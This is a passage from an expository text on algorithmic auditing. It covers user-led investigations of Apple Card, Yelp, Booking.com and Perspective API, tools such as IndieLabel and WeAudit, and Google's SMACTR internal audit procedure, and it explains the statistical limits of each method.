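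The posts were also a selected sample. Suppose that in 1% of couples, one spouse gets ten times the other's limit for reasons unrelated to sex. Among 10,000 couples, that would be 100 couples, and the husband would have the higher limit in about 50 of them. Those 50 couples could post a long thread of true stories, while the other 50 would have no reason to join a discussion of discrimination against women. The tweets were good evidence that a few couples had received very different limits, but they could not show that women in general received lower limits than men.

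### What the regulator compared

The Goldman Sachs bank that issued the Apple Card had a New York charter, so it came under the New York State Department of Financial Services, which enforces fair-lending law. According to the department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), its staff read several thousand pages of records and written answers, met with Apple and Goldman Sachs, and interviewed people who had complained. They also obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants for the period from the card's launch to the first complaints.

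The law recognises two forms of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment is the intentional use of a forbidden characteristic such as sex. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral leads to unequal outcomes for a protected group. The department found no policy of giving women lower limits and no sign that the bank had deliberately judged them by a different standard. To look for disparate impact, its statisticians used regression analysis. In a simplified form, applied to credit limits, the method fits an equation like this:

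limit = a + b × woman + c × credit characteristics + error

Here "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and "credit characteristics" includes things like income, debts and past borrowing. The number b is the average difference in outcome between women and men with the same credit characteristics. If b is close to zero, the bank treats similar applicants alike. The department reported that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and that the analysis did not point to any violation.

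This does not tell us whether women and men received the same limits on average. According to the equation, the average gap has two parts:

women's average limit − men's average limit = b + c × (women's average characteristics − men's average characteristics)

If each extra year of credit history adds $500 to a limit, and the women who apply have two years less history on average than the men, their limits will be $1,000 lower on average even if b is zero. An analyst who reports no difference between similar applicants and a journalist who reports an average gap of $1,000 would both be right.

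The spouses asked why two people who shared their money should get different offers. The department called it a common misconception that sharing finances entitles a couple to equal terms. Spouses in the couples who complained typically had different credit scores and other differences in their credit files. Sometimes only one was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. The application asked for all sources of income, including a spouse's, so shared income could count for both, but one spouse's record of repaying loans could not count for the other. Apple Card also did not allow authorised users, who spend on another person's account without applying, so each spouse had to qualify separately.

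At the department's request, the bank explained its decision for each person who had sent the department a discrimination complaint. It could always name the factors responsible, such as missed payments or existing debt, and none was unlawful. But the report does not specifically explain the twentyfold gap that started the affair. Hansson's household was in a community property state, where the law treats most of a couple's earnings as jointly owned. New York is not one, so their applications were presumably not among the 400,000 that the department analysed.

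### How far to trust the regulator's finding

There were enough applicants that chance could have had little effect on the result. If half of them were women and about half were approved, the margin of error on the difference in approval rates would be only about 0.3 percentage points. The records also included applicants who had no complaint. Any serious doubt about the result therefore has to concern the method, about which the department published very little. It did not give an estimate of b, list the characteristics it held constant or explain how it knew which applicants were women.

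The last omission matters because US rules generally stop card issuers from asking applicants their sex. Examiners often infer it from first names, using government records of how many girls and boys received each name. If the department did this, errors in inferring sex would have made any gap look smaller. For example, if there were equal numbers of men and women and 5% of each were put in the wrong group, each group would include 5% of the other sex, and a true gap of $1,000 would appear as $900. Errors on that scale could help to hide a small gap but not a large one.

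The choice of characteristics to hold constant could matter much more. If wives have thinner credit files because couples tend to put the mortgage in the husband's name, comparing only people with similar files leaves that part of the gap unmeasured. The department acknowledged that credit scores can reflect a long history of discrimination even when a lender considers only financial facts, and that its findings did not show that access to credit is equal.

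A more demanding test of disparate impact would start with the unadjusted gap between women and men. The auditor would then check that each factor behind the gap predicts repayment, and look for another model that predicts repayment as well with a smaller gap. The report includes neither the unadjusted gap nor a search for such a model. The department held that the law lets lenders offer different terms when creditworthiness differs. That may be legally correct, but it makes the finding of "no unlawful discrimination" narrower than it sounds. The investigation is strong evidence that the bank did not give women worse terms than men with the same credit file, but it provides almost no evidence about whether women as a group got lower limits.

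The complainants were right about the lack of explanation. They didn't need anyone else's records to show this, since each of them knew what the bank had told them. Federal law required the bank to give reasons for refusing credit, but not for setting a low limit. The department found that Goldman Sachs, under pressure to launch by a set date, seemed unprepared for customers who would be surprised by its decisions. The bank could explain those decisions when a regulator asked, but had not explained them to customers. Apple and the bank later put an explanation of the process on the card's website. In June 2020 they also started a programme to help rejected applicants qualify, which had enrolled more than 70,000 people and approved nearly 5,000 by the time of the report.

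### What Yelp's business owners saw

Yelp publishes customers' reviews of local businesses and gives each business a rating of up to five stars. An automated filter hides reviews it classes as unreliable, largely according to how active the reviewer has been on the site, and these don't count towards the rating. A hidden review can reappear later. *Fake It Till You Make It*, a study of review fraud by Luca and Zervas, found that the filter hid roughly 16% of restaurant reviews. By changing a rating, the filter can seriously affect a small firm. Shen and colleagues cite research in which an extra half star made restaurants 30–49% more likely to fill their seats.

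Many owners came to believe that Yelp used the filter to sell advertising. They said Yelp's sales staff had phoned to offer adverts, and that after they declined, good reviews disappeared and bad ones became more prominent. Shen and colleagues date this audit to about 2011, but the main lawsuit dates back to early 2010, according to *Ninth Circuit Says Yelp Doesn’t Extort Businesses* (2014), a post on Eric Goldman's blog.

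The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that ruled on that lawsuit, set out the owners' allegations in *Levitt v. Yelp! Inc* (2014). Boris Levitt, who restored furniture, alleged that two days after he turned down an advert he lost several five-star reviews, which cut his rating from 4.5 stars to 3.5. Tracy Chan, a dentist, alleged that nine five-star reviews vanished two or three days after she declined to advertise, and that her rating fell from five stars to three. She said that some of the reviews came back within days of her buying advertising, raising her rating to four, and that good reviews disappeared again when she refused to buy more and later cancelled.

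Chan's account is better evidence than Levitt's, because her rating seemed to move both up and down with her dealings with Yelp. But she was describing about two years of fluctuations, and over that long a period anyone can find a sales call or a quarrel near many of the dips. Some owners also reported what sales staff had told them, including an animal hospital that alleged a Yelp representative had offered to hide negative reviews if it advertised. If true, this would be more direct evidence of a cause than any pattern in the ratings, although a salesperson may promise something the company's software doesn't do.

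On Yelp's forums, owners and reviewers discussed other explanations. They suggested that the filter might tend to remove reviews that were very short or very extreme, or that came from people with no profile picture and few friends on the site. Some reviewers visited businesses and posted reviews to see whether they would stay up. These trials could show something about whose reviews the filter tended to keep, but not whether a business's refusal to buy advertising made any difference.

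### What would test the Yelp claim

Yelp ratings changed all the time, and Yelp's staff called many businesses. Suppose 5% of businesses see a noticeable drop in any given week for reasons unrelated to advertising. If 10,000 owners decline to advertise over a year, about 500 will see their rating fall within a week of declining. Each could truthfully report what Levitt reported, even if the sales department had no influence on the filter.

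An auditor therefore needs to know what happened to similar businesses that received no call. One suitable method is a difference-in-differences comparison:

effect = (change among businesses that declined) − (change among businesses that received no call)

Suppose the share of five-star reviews hidden by the filter rises from 14% to 20% among owners who turned down a sales call, and from 14% to 19% among owners whom nobody called. Five of the six points would then reflect something that affected everyone, such as an update to the filter. Only the remaining point could be a response to the refusal, and even that might have another cause. A business that suddenly gains many five-star reviews might get sales calls because it seems to be growing, and the filter might hide more of its reviews because they look planted. Choosing at random which businesses to call would remove this problem.

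Outsiders could have tracked the public pages, but only Yelp had a full record of which businesses it had called, when, and what each owner had answered. It also had the logs that could show whether an employee had intervened in the filtering.

Comparing advertisers with other businesses is easier but less informative. Advertisers could pay to put a favourite review at the top of their page and keep competitors' adverts off it, so their pages would have looked better even if the filter treated all businesses alike.

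### What the courts and the FTC decided

The owners never saw Yelp's records. A federal trial court dismissed their lawsuit for failing to state a valid claim, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in September 2014. At that stage, judges ask whether the alleged facts would break the law if they were true, so neither side had to prove anything about the filter.

The claim that mattered most to the owners failed. The appeals court ruled that manipulating reviews to sell adverts, "assuming it occurred", would not be extortion. It reasoned that Chan had no legal right to positive reviews on Yelp's website and that Yelp was entitled to charge for advertising, so using reviews to sell adverts was at most "hard bargaining". The judges added that some other legal claim might cover such conduct.

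Two of the businesses had also alleged that Yelp wrote negative reviews itself. The court did find the facts insufficient for this claim. It said a competitor, an unhappy customer using a false name or an angry neighbour could just as well have written a review that matched no customer record.

The judges in the Yelp case rejected the extortion claim about hidden reviews on legal grounds, and nobody tested statistical evidence. Shen and colleagues therefore misdescribe the ruling when they write that the case was dismissed for lack of scientific evidence. The decision is also not evidence that Yelp kept advertising and filtering separate.

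The same paper's count of lawsuits also looks wrong. Shen and colleagues refer to almost 700 lawsuits against Yelp, but one of the sources they cite, MuckRock's *Read nearly 700 FTC complaints regarding Yelp*, reports nearly 700 complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. A member of the public obtained them through a records request. Filing a complaint is free and puts no evidence before a judge. The most common accusation was that Yelp traded good reviews for money, but others concerned wrong addresses or false reports that a business had closed. By April 2014 the total had passed 2,000, according to Consumerist's *Yelp’s Controversial Business Tactics Contribute To 2,000 Complaints Received by FTC* (2014). Neither total can be converted to a rate, because nobody counted the owners who declined to advertise and noticed no change.

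Yelp announced in January 2015 that the FTC had closed an inquiry into the company without action after nearly a year. It was the agency's second inquiry into Yelp, according to Snyder's *Yelp says FTC has dropped inquiry into its reviews* (2015). In a blog post quoted in Engadget's *Yelp* (2015), the company said the FTC had looked at the review software, what sales staff told businesses, and how Yelp prevented employees from manipulating ratings. Those were the right subjects, and the agency had legal powers that the business owners lacked, so the outcome counts somewhat in Yelp's favour. But the account is Yelp's own and contains no data, and an agency can also drop a case because the law is unclear or because it has more urgent work.

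### Booking.com's lowest score

Booking.com asked guests to rate several aspects of their stay and used an algorithm to turn the ratings into an overall score out of 10. Some unhappy guests chose the lowest rating for everything, expecting a score of 0 or 1, and got 2.5. A scale with four options worth 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 points would produce this result, because an average can't be lower than the lowest option.

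Shen and colleagues report that many guests discovered the minimum score separately. The site had no forum where they could compare notes, so they put warnings in their hotel reviews. Some tried other combinations of marks to see how the score changed. Guests disagreed about whether the site was inflating mediocre hotels' scores on purpose, scoring everything too generously, or miscalculating.

Booking.com guests could prove that the lowest possible score was 2.5 because they knew every mark they gave and could see the resulting score. If the lowest mark for everything gives 2.5, and guests at other hotels get the same result, the obvious explanation is a fixed rule. Guests didn't need to see anyone else's records or know how many people had stayed at the hotel. But Yelp might hide a review because of the reviewer's history, other reviewers' behaviour or a recent change to the software, and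 the business owner could see none of these in full.

The guests could not work out from their own reviews how far the floor distorted the scores that other travellers relied on. A rough calculation shows what to expect. Suppose guests' opinions run evenly from 0 to 10 and the site squeezes them into the range from 2.5 to 10:

displayed score = 2.5 + 0.75 × intended score

A hotel that its guests would rate 2 then appears with a 4, a 5 becomes 6.25, and a 9 becomes 9.25. Because the worst hotels gain the most, the scores sit closer together, and travellers can learn less from them about which hotels to avoid.

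*Be careful; things can be worse than they appear* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2017) compared the ratings of 803 hotels on Booking.com and two other booking sites. One of the researchers had run into a problem with Booking.com's ratings while using the site. Its scores were significantly higher than the other sites', by up to 37%, particularly for hotels of low to medium quality. Comparing the same hotel across sites holds the building and staff constant, unlike a simple comparison of average scores. The guests may still differ, because different sites may attract travellers with different standards. But a minimum score would explain why the difference was concentrated among the weaker hotels, which more generous guests alone would not. The team also analysed reviews by 162 users who had discovered the problem for themselves.

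Guests had already proved this, and the researchers measured its effect. They didn't need the company's help because the hotel scores were public. Credit limits are private, so an outside team could not have studied Apple Card in the same way.

Like other black-box audits, these could not establish intent. A designer who wanted a simple four-step scale and one who wanted to protect weak hotels could have written the same code.

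### Publicity did not depend on proof

Booking.com's users had the best evidence of the three groups but attracted the least attention. The Yelp owners never established their central claim, yet they generated years of news coverage, thousands of complaints and a federal inquiry. Shen and colleagues suggest this was because the owners' livelihoods were at stake, whereas a hotel guest risked a bad booking, and because the owners could organise on Yelp's own forums. An accusation of extortion probably also attracts more news coverage than an error in an average.

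Remedies also depended only loosely on proof. Goldman Sachs raised the two women's limits within days, before anyone had compared the women with other applicants. Booking.com eventually lowered its minimum score to 1 and let guests choose the overall score themselves. Shen and colleagues think the user audit probably contributed indirectly to these changes, though other causes are possible. Li and colleagues think publicity and outrage matter more than careful testing in user-led audits generally, including the audit of the image cropper.

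Publicity can still help to produce evidence. New York's regulator opened its investigation after the tweets about Apple Card, and without them perhaps nobody would have run a regression on 400,000 applications. Business owners' complaints about Yelp also drew the FTC's attention, but the agency ended its inquiry without publishing data, so the public still had no measure of what happened to businesses that declined to buy adverts from Yelp.

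## Perspective API: giving ordinary users tools to run an audit

The people who tested Twitter's cropper chose their own photographs, and Yelp's business owners had little evidence beyond their own pages. Both groups could find examples but had no good way to sample or count. Researchers have since built tools that let people without technical training look through thousands of a system's outputs, collect evidence and write a report. But the builder of such a tool makes some of the choices that Twitter's users made for themselves, including which system to test and what a report has to contain.

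One such tool is IndieLabel, a web application that Lam, Gordon and colleagues tried out on Perspective API in *End-User Audits* (2022). Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores how toxic a piece of text is. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), publishers such as The New York Times and El País use it to flag comments for human review, or to label or reject them automatically.

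Lam, Pan and colleagues note in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that earlier expert audits of Perspective found higher toxicity scores for text that mentioned race or gender, or that used phrases associated with African American English. The team could therefore compare lay auditors' findings with what experts already knew.

### How IndieLabel works

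The auditor first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the boundary between toxic and non-toxic, where a few ratings are most useful for estimating the auditor's own threshold.

IndieLabel then predicts how the auditor would rate thousands of other comments. It does this with collaborative filtering, a technique common in film recommendations. Roughly, the software finds people whose past ratings resemble the auditor's and fills in the missing ratings from theirs. It needs the classifier's training data with each rater's answers kept separate, because averages would hide the differences between people. Black-box access to Perspective would not provide that data. The prediction takes about 30 seconds, whereas rating 2,000 comments by hand, at ten seconds each, would take about five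 and a half hours.

Next, the auditor picks a topic from a menu or defines one with a list of words. A chart shows where Perspective's scores agree with the auditor's predicted ratings and where they differ. The auditor can open the comments behind the chart, select some as evidence and add notes on why they are or aren't toxic. The auditor can then send the resulting report to the developer. Auditing several topics takes about half an hour.

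In this audit, the auditor judges Perspective against their own opinion. IndieLabel therefore measures disagreement between a classifier and one person, and someone still has to argue that the classifier, rather than the person, is wrong.

### What the 17 auditors found

Lam and colleagues recruited 17 people without technical backgrounds. Working independently, the participants found the same kinds of problems experts had reported. They also found that Perspective gave low toxicity scores to veiled hate that perpetuates stigma, and high scores to slurs marginalised groups have reclaimed. Some participants thought it flagged too much discussion of sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault.

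Stanford HAI says nobody had flagged some of these issues before. The paper calls them "previously underreported", which is safer, since it is hard to be sure that no expert had noticed them. Other evidence supports the finding on reclaimed slurs. When researchers asked members of marginalised communities to judge posts containing such slurs, Perspective's scores matched their judgements poorly. Experts auditing commercial moderation tools have found the same over-flagging.

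The 17 auditors sometimes disagreed. On a slur for people with intellectual disabilities, some objected only when the writer used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether. Even within the group that a slur targets, people can disagree about whether a use is hateful. Michelle Lam, who led the project, told Stanford HAI that developers should see these differences and decide explicitly what position to build into their system. Although users lead the audit, the company makes the final decision. Seventeen people are also too few to show the company how common each view is.

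### Evidence that rests on predicted opinions

Most of what the chart displays is a model's guess about the auditor. For any one comment, let u be the rating the auditor would really give, û the predicted rating and s Perspective's score on the same scale. The gap that the tool can measure is

û − s = (u − s) + (û − u)

The first bracket is real disagreement and the second is prediction error. Some comments will have the largest gaps because Perspective's score is far from the auditor's view, and others because the model predicted that view incorrectly.

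Suppose the auditor disagrees with Perspective about 200 of 2,000 comments, and the model wrongly predicts whether the auditor would call a comment toxic in 15% of cases. It will correctly show 170 of the 200 disagreements but add 270 false ones from the other 1,800 comments. Only 39% of the disagreements on the chart would be real, and the disagreement rate would appear to be 22% when the true rate is 10%.

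According to Stanford HAI, Lam's team showed that 20 labels were enough to train the model, but whether they are enough for an audit depends on what the auditor wants to claim. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) tried the same kind of prediction with other models, using data in which each person had rated 20 comments from 0 to 4. Their best model used each rater's demographic details, survey answers and past ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, which matched the best earlier result on that dataset. The same model given only the text was off by 0.75, so the personal information reduced the error by less than a fifth.

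Jaggi and colleagues also tried a form of collaborative filtering, which was off by about 0.8 points and barely improved on their baseline. IndieLabel's version is different, so its errors may be smaller. Some error is also unavoidable, because people don't always give the same comment the same rating twice. Still, an average error of 0.6 points would misclassify many borderline comments.

Predicting from demographic groups instead would probably be worse. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), the source of the dataset that Jaggi's team used, tuning a classifier to each user improved accuracy by 86% over a single threshold for everyone. Tuning it to groups defined by one trait, such as age, improved accuracy by at most 20.6%.

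More worryingly, the errors may be largest for people with unusual views. If few of the original raters regarded a word as reclaimed, the software has little data from people who share that view, and its predictions will tend towards the majority's opinion. The auditor would then miss a disagreement they would have wanted to report. The participants did find the problem with reclaimed slurs, perhaps because they could define their own topics and read the comments themselves.

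Reading the comments also makes the reports trustworthy. Once an auditor has read a comment and chosen it as evidence, the disagreement no longer depends on a prediction, and it shows that such disagreements exist. A percentage taken from the chart is much weaker evidence because it still depends on predictions. To estimate how common disagreements are, the auditor could rate a random sample of the topic's comments, including ones where the model predicts agreement. If 15 out of 50 were real disagreements, the estimate would be 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 44%. Rating 50 comments at ten seconds each would take less than ten minutes.

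### How experience steers the search

IndieLabel can only examine topics that occur to the auditor. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied where such ideas come from. They interviewed 23 people who thought aloud while using Google Images, then asked them to keep a diary of possible algorithmic harms for 14 days. Some later joined workshops of three to five people to discuss what they had found.

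The researchers began with searches where they expected bias, such as "wedding". Participants usually spotted the expected problem, and many noticed others, such as the absence of disabled people. When they chose their own searches, they drew heavily on their lives. One participant searched for "gamer" after talking with a partner about how male the video game community was. Others got ideas from films or the news.

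This is largely why users find things that experts miss, but it also means that the choice of users limits what an audit can find. Nobody who described themselves as "very conservative" volunteered for the study, and women outnumbered men by two to one even though the researchers invited every man who completed the form. DeVos and colleagues suggest that the subject mattered more to people from marginalised groups. Such a sample is better placed to notice harms to those groups than harms to other people.

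Experience also affected how people interpreted the results. Some participants searched for a term because they expected bias, saw little or no evidence of it, and still concluded that they had been right, which DeVos and colleagues suspect was confirmation bias. In the results for "beautiful woman", one person thought every race was represented, while many others saw a lack of racial diversity. When the results included one or two pictures of people from a certain group, some participants thought the group was under-represented and others thought it was represented well enough.

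The diaries produced 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. DeVos and colleagues describe all of them as supported by evidence, but only 84 gave any indication that an algorithm was involved, and only 77 described the problem as both algorithmic and harmful. The researchers had encouraged people to submit cases they were unsure about and paid $5 for each report, up to $30, so many doubtful reports were to be expected. An audit run this way will probably require a lot of sorting to separate the relevant reports from the rest.

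### What groups add

In the workshops, participants read each other's diary reports with the names removed, picked one and wrote a joint report on it. They were good at identifying missing information. In one report, a user complained that YouTube kept recommending game-design videos aimed at men. The group wanted to know the user's age and gender, whether the browser was in private mode and whether the user often watched similar videos. A researcher would ask the same questions, because any of these factors might explain the recommendations.

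Another report concerned a Google Images search for "pretty ear piercings" that returned only pictures of white women. One participant wondered whether the picture came from a jewellery company's advert rather than a search. The groups often couldn't settle such questions because they had no way to ask the person who had made the report, and DeVos and colleagues recommend giving them one. One group didn't think about missing information until a question on the report form prompted it, so a well-designed form can also improve an audit.

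Group discussion can also lead members to agree too easily. The workshop on ear piercings included a non-binary person, yet its final report used the phrase "how we act as women". DeVos and colleagues think people with similar backgrounds may miss things that a more varied group would notice, but may also feel freer to raise new ideas with each other.

### When companies recruit the auditors

Companies have begun to recruit users to test their products. Google's AI Test Kitchen invited people to try its experimental chatbots and report problems, and OpenAI ran a feedback contest for ChatGPT. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies to learn how such efforts work, and published the results in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*. All 12 had already involved users in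 looking for harmful behaviour, through single sessions, group workshops or large crowdsourcing projects.

The practitioners wanted users to find problems their own teams had overlooked, and to explain how a problem felt to the people affected. Evidence from users also helped some practitioners argue for fairness work inside companies that might not otherwise have done it.

Practitioners found it difficult to recruit auditors with the right identities and experiences for each task. Suppose 5% of users would recognise a particular harm. If a company picks 20 auditors at random, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of them would recognise it. The company can improve the odds by recruiting from the affected group, but then it has to ask people about their race, health or sexuality, and practitioners reported privacy and legal concerns about user audits.

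They also struggled with how to reward auditors. Paying for each report, as DeVos and colleagues did, encourages people to submit weak cases. A flat fee avoids this but gives them no reason to keep looking after the first hour.

Users without instructions may waste time, but instructions written by the product team tend to steer them towards what the team already had in mind.

The practitioners then had to turn the reports into something their colleagues could act on, usually numbers. Majority voting is a common way to combine many people's judgements, and collecting several votes per item helps weed out careless answers. But if one auditor in 20 recognises a slur and the other 19 see nothing wrong, the majority vote removes the kind of finding the company recruited users to get. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners saw this risk. A company could give more weight to auditors with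 relevant experience, but its staff would have to decide whose experience is relevant.

Even a well-run audit can fail to change anything. Practitioners mentioned the risk of bad publicity, and profit motives that worked against protecting marginalised groups. They had already persuaded their employers to try user auditing, so the obstacles are probably greater at companies that haven't tried it. In these audits, the company chooses the system and the auditors, usually keeps the reports, and decides whether to fix anything or publish the findings.

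### WeAudit and the link to developers

*WeAudit* (2025) aims to make user reports more useful to the people who build AI systems. Its designers worked with users and industry practitioners on a platform for auditing generative AI, where users investigate a system, discuss their findings with others and write structured reports. The designers use the term "user auditing" even when practitioners or other experts do some of the work, so it covers both user-led and user-assisted audits.

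The WeAudit study had two stages. First, 45 people spent three weeks using WeAudit to look for harms in Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model. Then ten practitioners who worked on generative AI assessed the design while consulting the users' reports. The team concluded that the platform helped users notice harms they might have overlooked and made their audits broader and deeper. The practitioners found the reports and discussions actionable.

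Testing the reports on practitioners was an improvement on asking only whether users liked the tool. But the practitioners could call a report actionable in an interview without having to spend money, delay a release or persuade a manager. A harder test would be to track the reports inside a company and count how many led to a change. Users can audit an open model such as Stable Diffusion without the developer's permission, but if the developer fixes a fault, the copies people have already downloaded will still have it.

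### Pooling reports from many people

WeAudit's users deliberately look for problems, but most people only come across one occasionally. Aggregated individual reporting collects their complaints in a shared database and tests whether some groups experience more failures than others. Drug regulators have long used reports of side effects in a similar way.

As with posts on social media, one group may report failures more readily than another. For two groups, A and B, the relationship is

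(reports per user in A) / (reports per user in B) = (failure rate in A / failure rate in B) × (reporting rate in A / reporting rate in B)

The reporting rate is the share of failures that users report. Suppose group A makes up 10% of users but sends 30% of the reports. Its members send about 3.9 times as many reports per person as everyone else. If there is good reason to think that their reporting rate is at most twice that of other users, their failure rate must be at least 1.9 times as high. The database can therefore support a disparity claim even though nobody knows either group's true failure rate.

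The conclusion depends on the assumption about reporting. After a news story about failures in group A, its members might become five times as likely to report them, and the whole difference could disappear. Organised campaigns or fake reports would have the same effect. The analyst also needs to know each group's share of the users, which often only the company knows.

Reports arrive one by one, so an analyst who runs a test after each new report needs a sequential test, which allows for repeated checking. An ordinary test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once has a much higher chance if the analyst runs it hundreds of times and stops at the first significant result.

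Users decide which experiences to report, and nobody has to predict their opinions. Whoever runs the database still has a lot of control, because the questions on the form determine which groups analysts can compare. If the form has no question about disability, analysts can't later find a disparity affecting disabled people.

### Auditing systems that answer each person differently

IndieLabel could compare every auditor with Perspective because Perspective gave a comment the same score whoever submitted it. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may give two people different answers to the same question. Testing it from a new account with a standard list of questions would show how it responds to new users, but perhaps not to regular ones. Some researchers therefore argue that auditors of personalised generative systems should examine whole interactions, including what the person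 wanted and what information the system already had about them.

Experts can measure whether a search engine's rankings are relevant or give fair exposure to different sources, but these measures may not capture what the results were like for the person searching. Participatory audits let users help judge the rankings, but users only supply data if experts still choose the queries and measures.

*Why am I seeing this* (2024) presents Privacy Auditing Sandbox, a tool that lets ordinary web users examine how their personal attributes relate to the content websites recommend to them. It gives users more control, and they don't have to wait for the website, a regulator or an advocacy group to run an audit. The results may help someone decide what to share online, but one person's results can't establish how a website treats a whole group.

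*MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a platform that a community can deploy to collect its members' real exchanges with language models. Members who donate conversations also record what they were trying to do and how well they thought it went. The community can then compare results between groups and look for recurring themes, starting from its own questions. The donated conversations are much closer to everyday use than a list of test prompts. They also let the community calculate how often a problem occurs among them, which it can't do from complaints alone. It still can't calculate a rate for all members if those who donate differ from those who don't.

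A donor's verdict is better evidence of whether they were satisfied than of whether the answer was right. Someone who asks about abortion law and gets a confident wrong answer may record the exchange as a success. To catch such errors, an expert has to check the transcripts, which may contain details of the donor's health or finances. A community that wants to keep control of its audit therefore has to decide who may read the conversations, how long to keep them and whether the model's developer gets a copy.

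### Where the reports go

IndieLabel's makers released it publicly with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a group that collects reports of flaws in AI systems. Users could send their findings to the alliance's AI Vulnerability Database without going through the company that ran the classifier. But the database can't force developers to respond, and Lam told Stanford HAI that without a company's cooperation, user auditors have to rely on public pressure. Some participants in the DeVos workshops had come to the same view. One wanted to give the group's report to a news agency because developers might ignore a problem that was making them money.

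Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jigsaw updated the model without numbering the versions, so the closure will leave published results that nobody can reproduce. An IndieLabel user who saved a comment and its score will still have evidence of how Perspective scored it, but nobody will be able to run the comment through Perspective again.

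## GPT-4o and internal review before release

Outsiders couldn't tell one version of Perspective from the next, because Jigsaw didn't number its updates. A company's own staff can compare a new version with the old one before release. They can also look through the training data and ask colleagues why they made particular design decisions. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, all but one of whom worked at Google, set out a procedure for using this access in an internal audit.

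Outside auditors usually see only a finished product's outputs, because companies treat training data and earlier versions of a model as trade secrets. Suppose a camera that detects smiles often misses them on older faces. An outsider can count the misses, but an internal auditor can find that 78% of the people in the training pictures were 45 or younger, ask who chose the pictures, and get the model retrained before launch. The company can also abandon the product then, before it harms anyone.

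### The SMACTR procedure

The SMACTR procedure is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. A dedicated team of employees checks a planned product against principles the company has declared, such as fairness or privacy. Much of the work consists of writing or finding documents, which the procedure calls artifacts. Raji and colleagues took the emphasis on documents partly from the medical device industry, where manufacturers must keep a file on every stage of a product's design.

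| Stage | From the auditors | From the product team |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment | Statement of principles; product requirements |
| Mapping | Map of the people involved; interview findings; first list of possible failures | Existing records of the system's development |
| Artifact collection | Checklist of required documents | Model card; datasheet for the training data |
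| Testing | Results of attempts to make the system fail; chart of ethical risks | |
| Reflection | Final risk analysis; summary report | Plan for fixing problems, written with the auditors |

A model card describes how a model works, what it is for and how well it performs for different groups. A datasheet explains where a dataset came from and how people collected it. The list of possible failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis, a standard tool in safety engineering. The team writes down each way the product could go wrong and what would follow, then tests the most serious possibilities first. All the documents go into a history file so somebody can later reconstruct the key decisions.

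Raji and colleagues want an internal ethics board with varied members to review the proposed project and record its views, but they don't require anyone to sign off on each stage. The audit review can't begin until the documents required by the checklist exist. After the audit, the company's leaders hear the findings and can review the plan for fixing problems. The auditors can advise against a release, but the procedure gives them no veto.

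### A smile detector and a child-abuse screening tool

In the paper's worked example, an invented consultancy called Company X has two invented clients. One wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

In scoping, the auditors find that the photo booth could do little harm beyond inconveniencing customers or making them feel excluded. During mapping, the team realises that the booth will fail more often for people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The model card includes a warning against treating a smile as proof of happiness, and the datasheet shows that the training pictures include few older people. In testing, the auditors use pictures meant to confuse the detector and find that it works less well for some under-represented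 groups. This could violate the company's fairness principle, and collecting images of faces could violate its privacy principle.

In the reflection stage, Company X considers retraining the model on more varied faces. It could also leave the smile trigger off until a customer chooses to use it, and explain on screen how it stores the pictures. The company could approve the product after making those changes.

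The screening tool is harder to approve. A false alarm might separate a family that could have recovered, and a missed case might lead to a child being injured or killed. The auditors test the tool on varied profiles to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. Raji and colleagues think the company might pause or cancel the project. An outside audit of the product's behaviour could hardly lead to that decision, because outsiders would have no product to test yet.

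The example contains an apparent error that shows how much an audit depends on its documents. The training pictures come from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, which the paper describes as 14.2% lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned. Those figures are almost certainly reversed. An engineer who trusted them and followed the advice to add under-represented groups would look for more pictures of light-skinned people.

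The auditors' risk ratings have a weakness too. They combine a failure's severity with its likelihood, which the auditors judge partly by how often the failure occurred in their tests. But the auditors deliberately look for failures in these tests, so the results show only that a failure can occur. Estimating how often it occurs would require a sample of ordinary customers.

### What the procedure leaves open

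Internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit. Raji and colleagues admit that this makes independence difficult, and warn that an audit can become a way to manage the company's reputation. Internal audits have controlled risk well in aviation and pharmaceuticals, but companies in those industries also face regulators and other outside checks.

The procedure doesn't set a standard for acceptable performance. If the smile detector works for 95% of younger customers and 88% of older ones, the auditors can report the gap, but someone else has to decide whether it is acceptable. The paper also doesn't cover how a company should choose which systems to audit. That choice matters for software that changes every few weeks, because the full procedure is slow by design and a company will be tempted to skip it for an update that looks minor.

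Company X and its clients are imaginary, so the example explains the method but is not evidence that it catches real faults. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018) provides evidence of what companies were finding at about that time. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten large companies, then surveyed 267 people across the industry.

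Interviewees often said that their teams learned about serious fairness problems from customer complaints or bad press. A software engineer working on image classification said you find out "if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was at least "very" accurate that their teams often discovered serious issues only after deployment, despite running user studies. Among those whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected that they had missed some.

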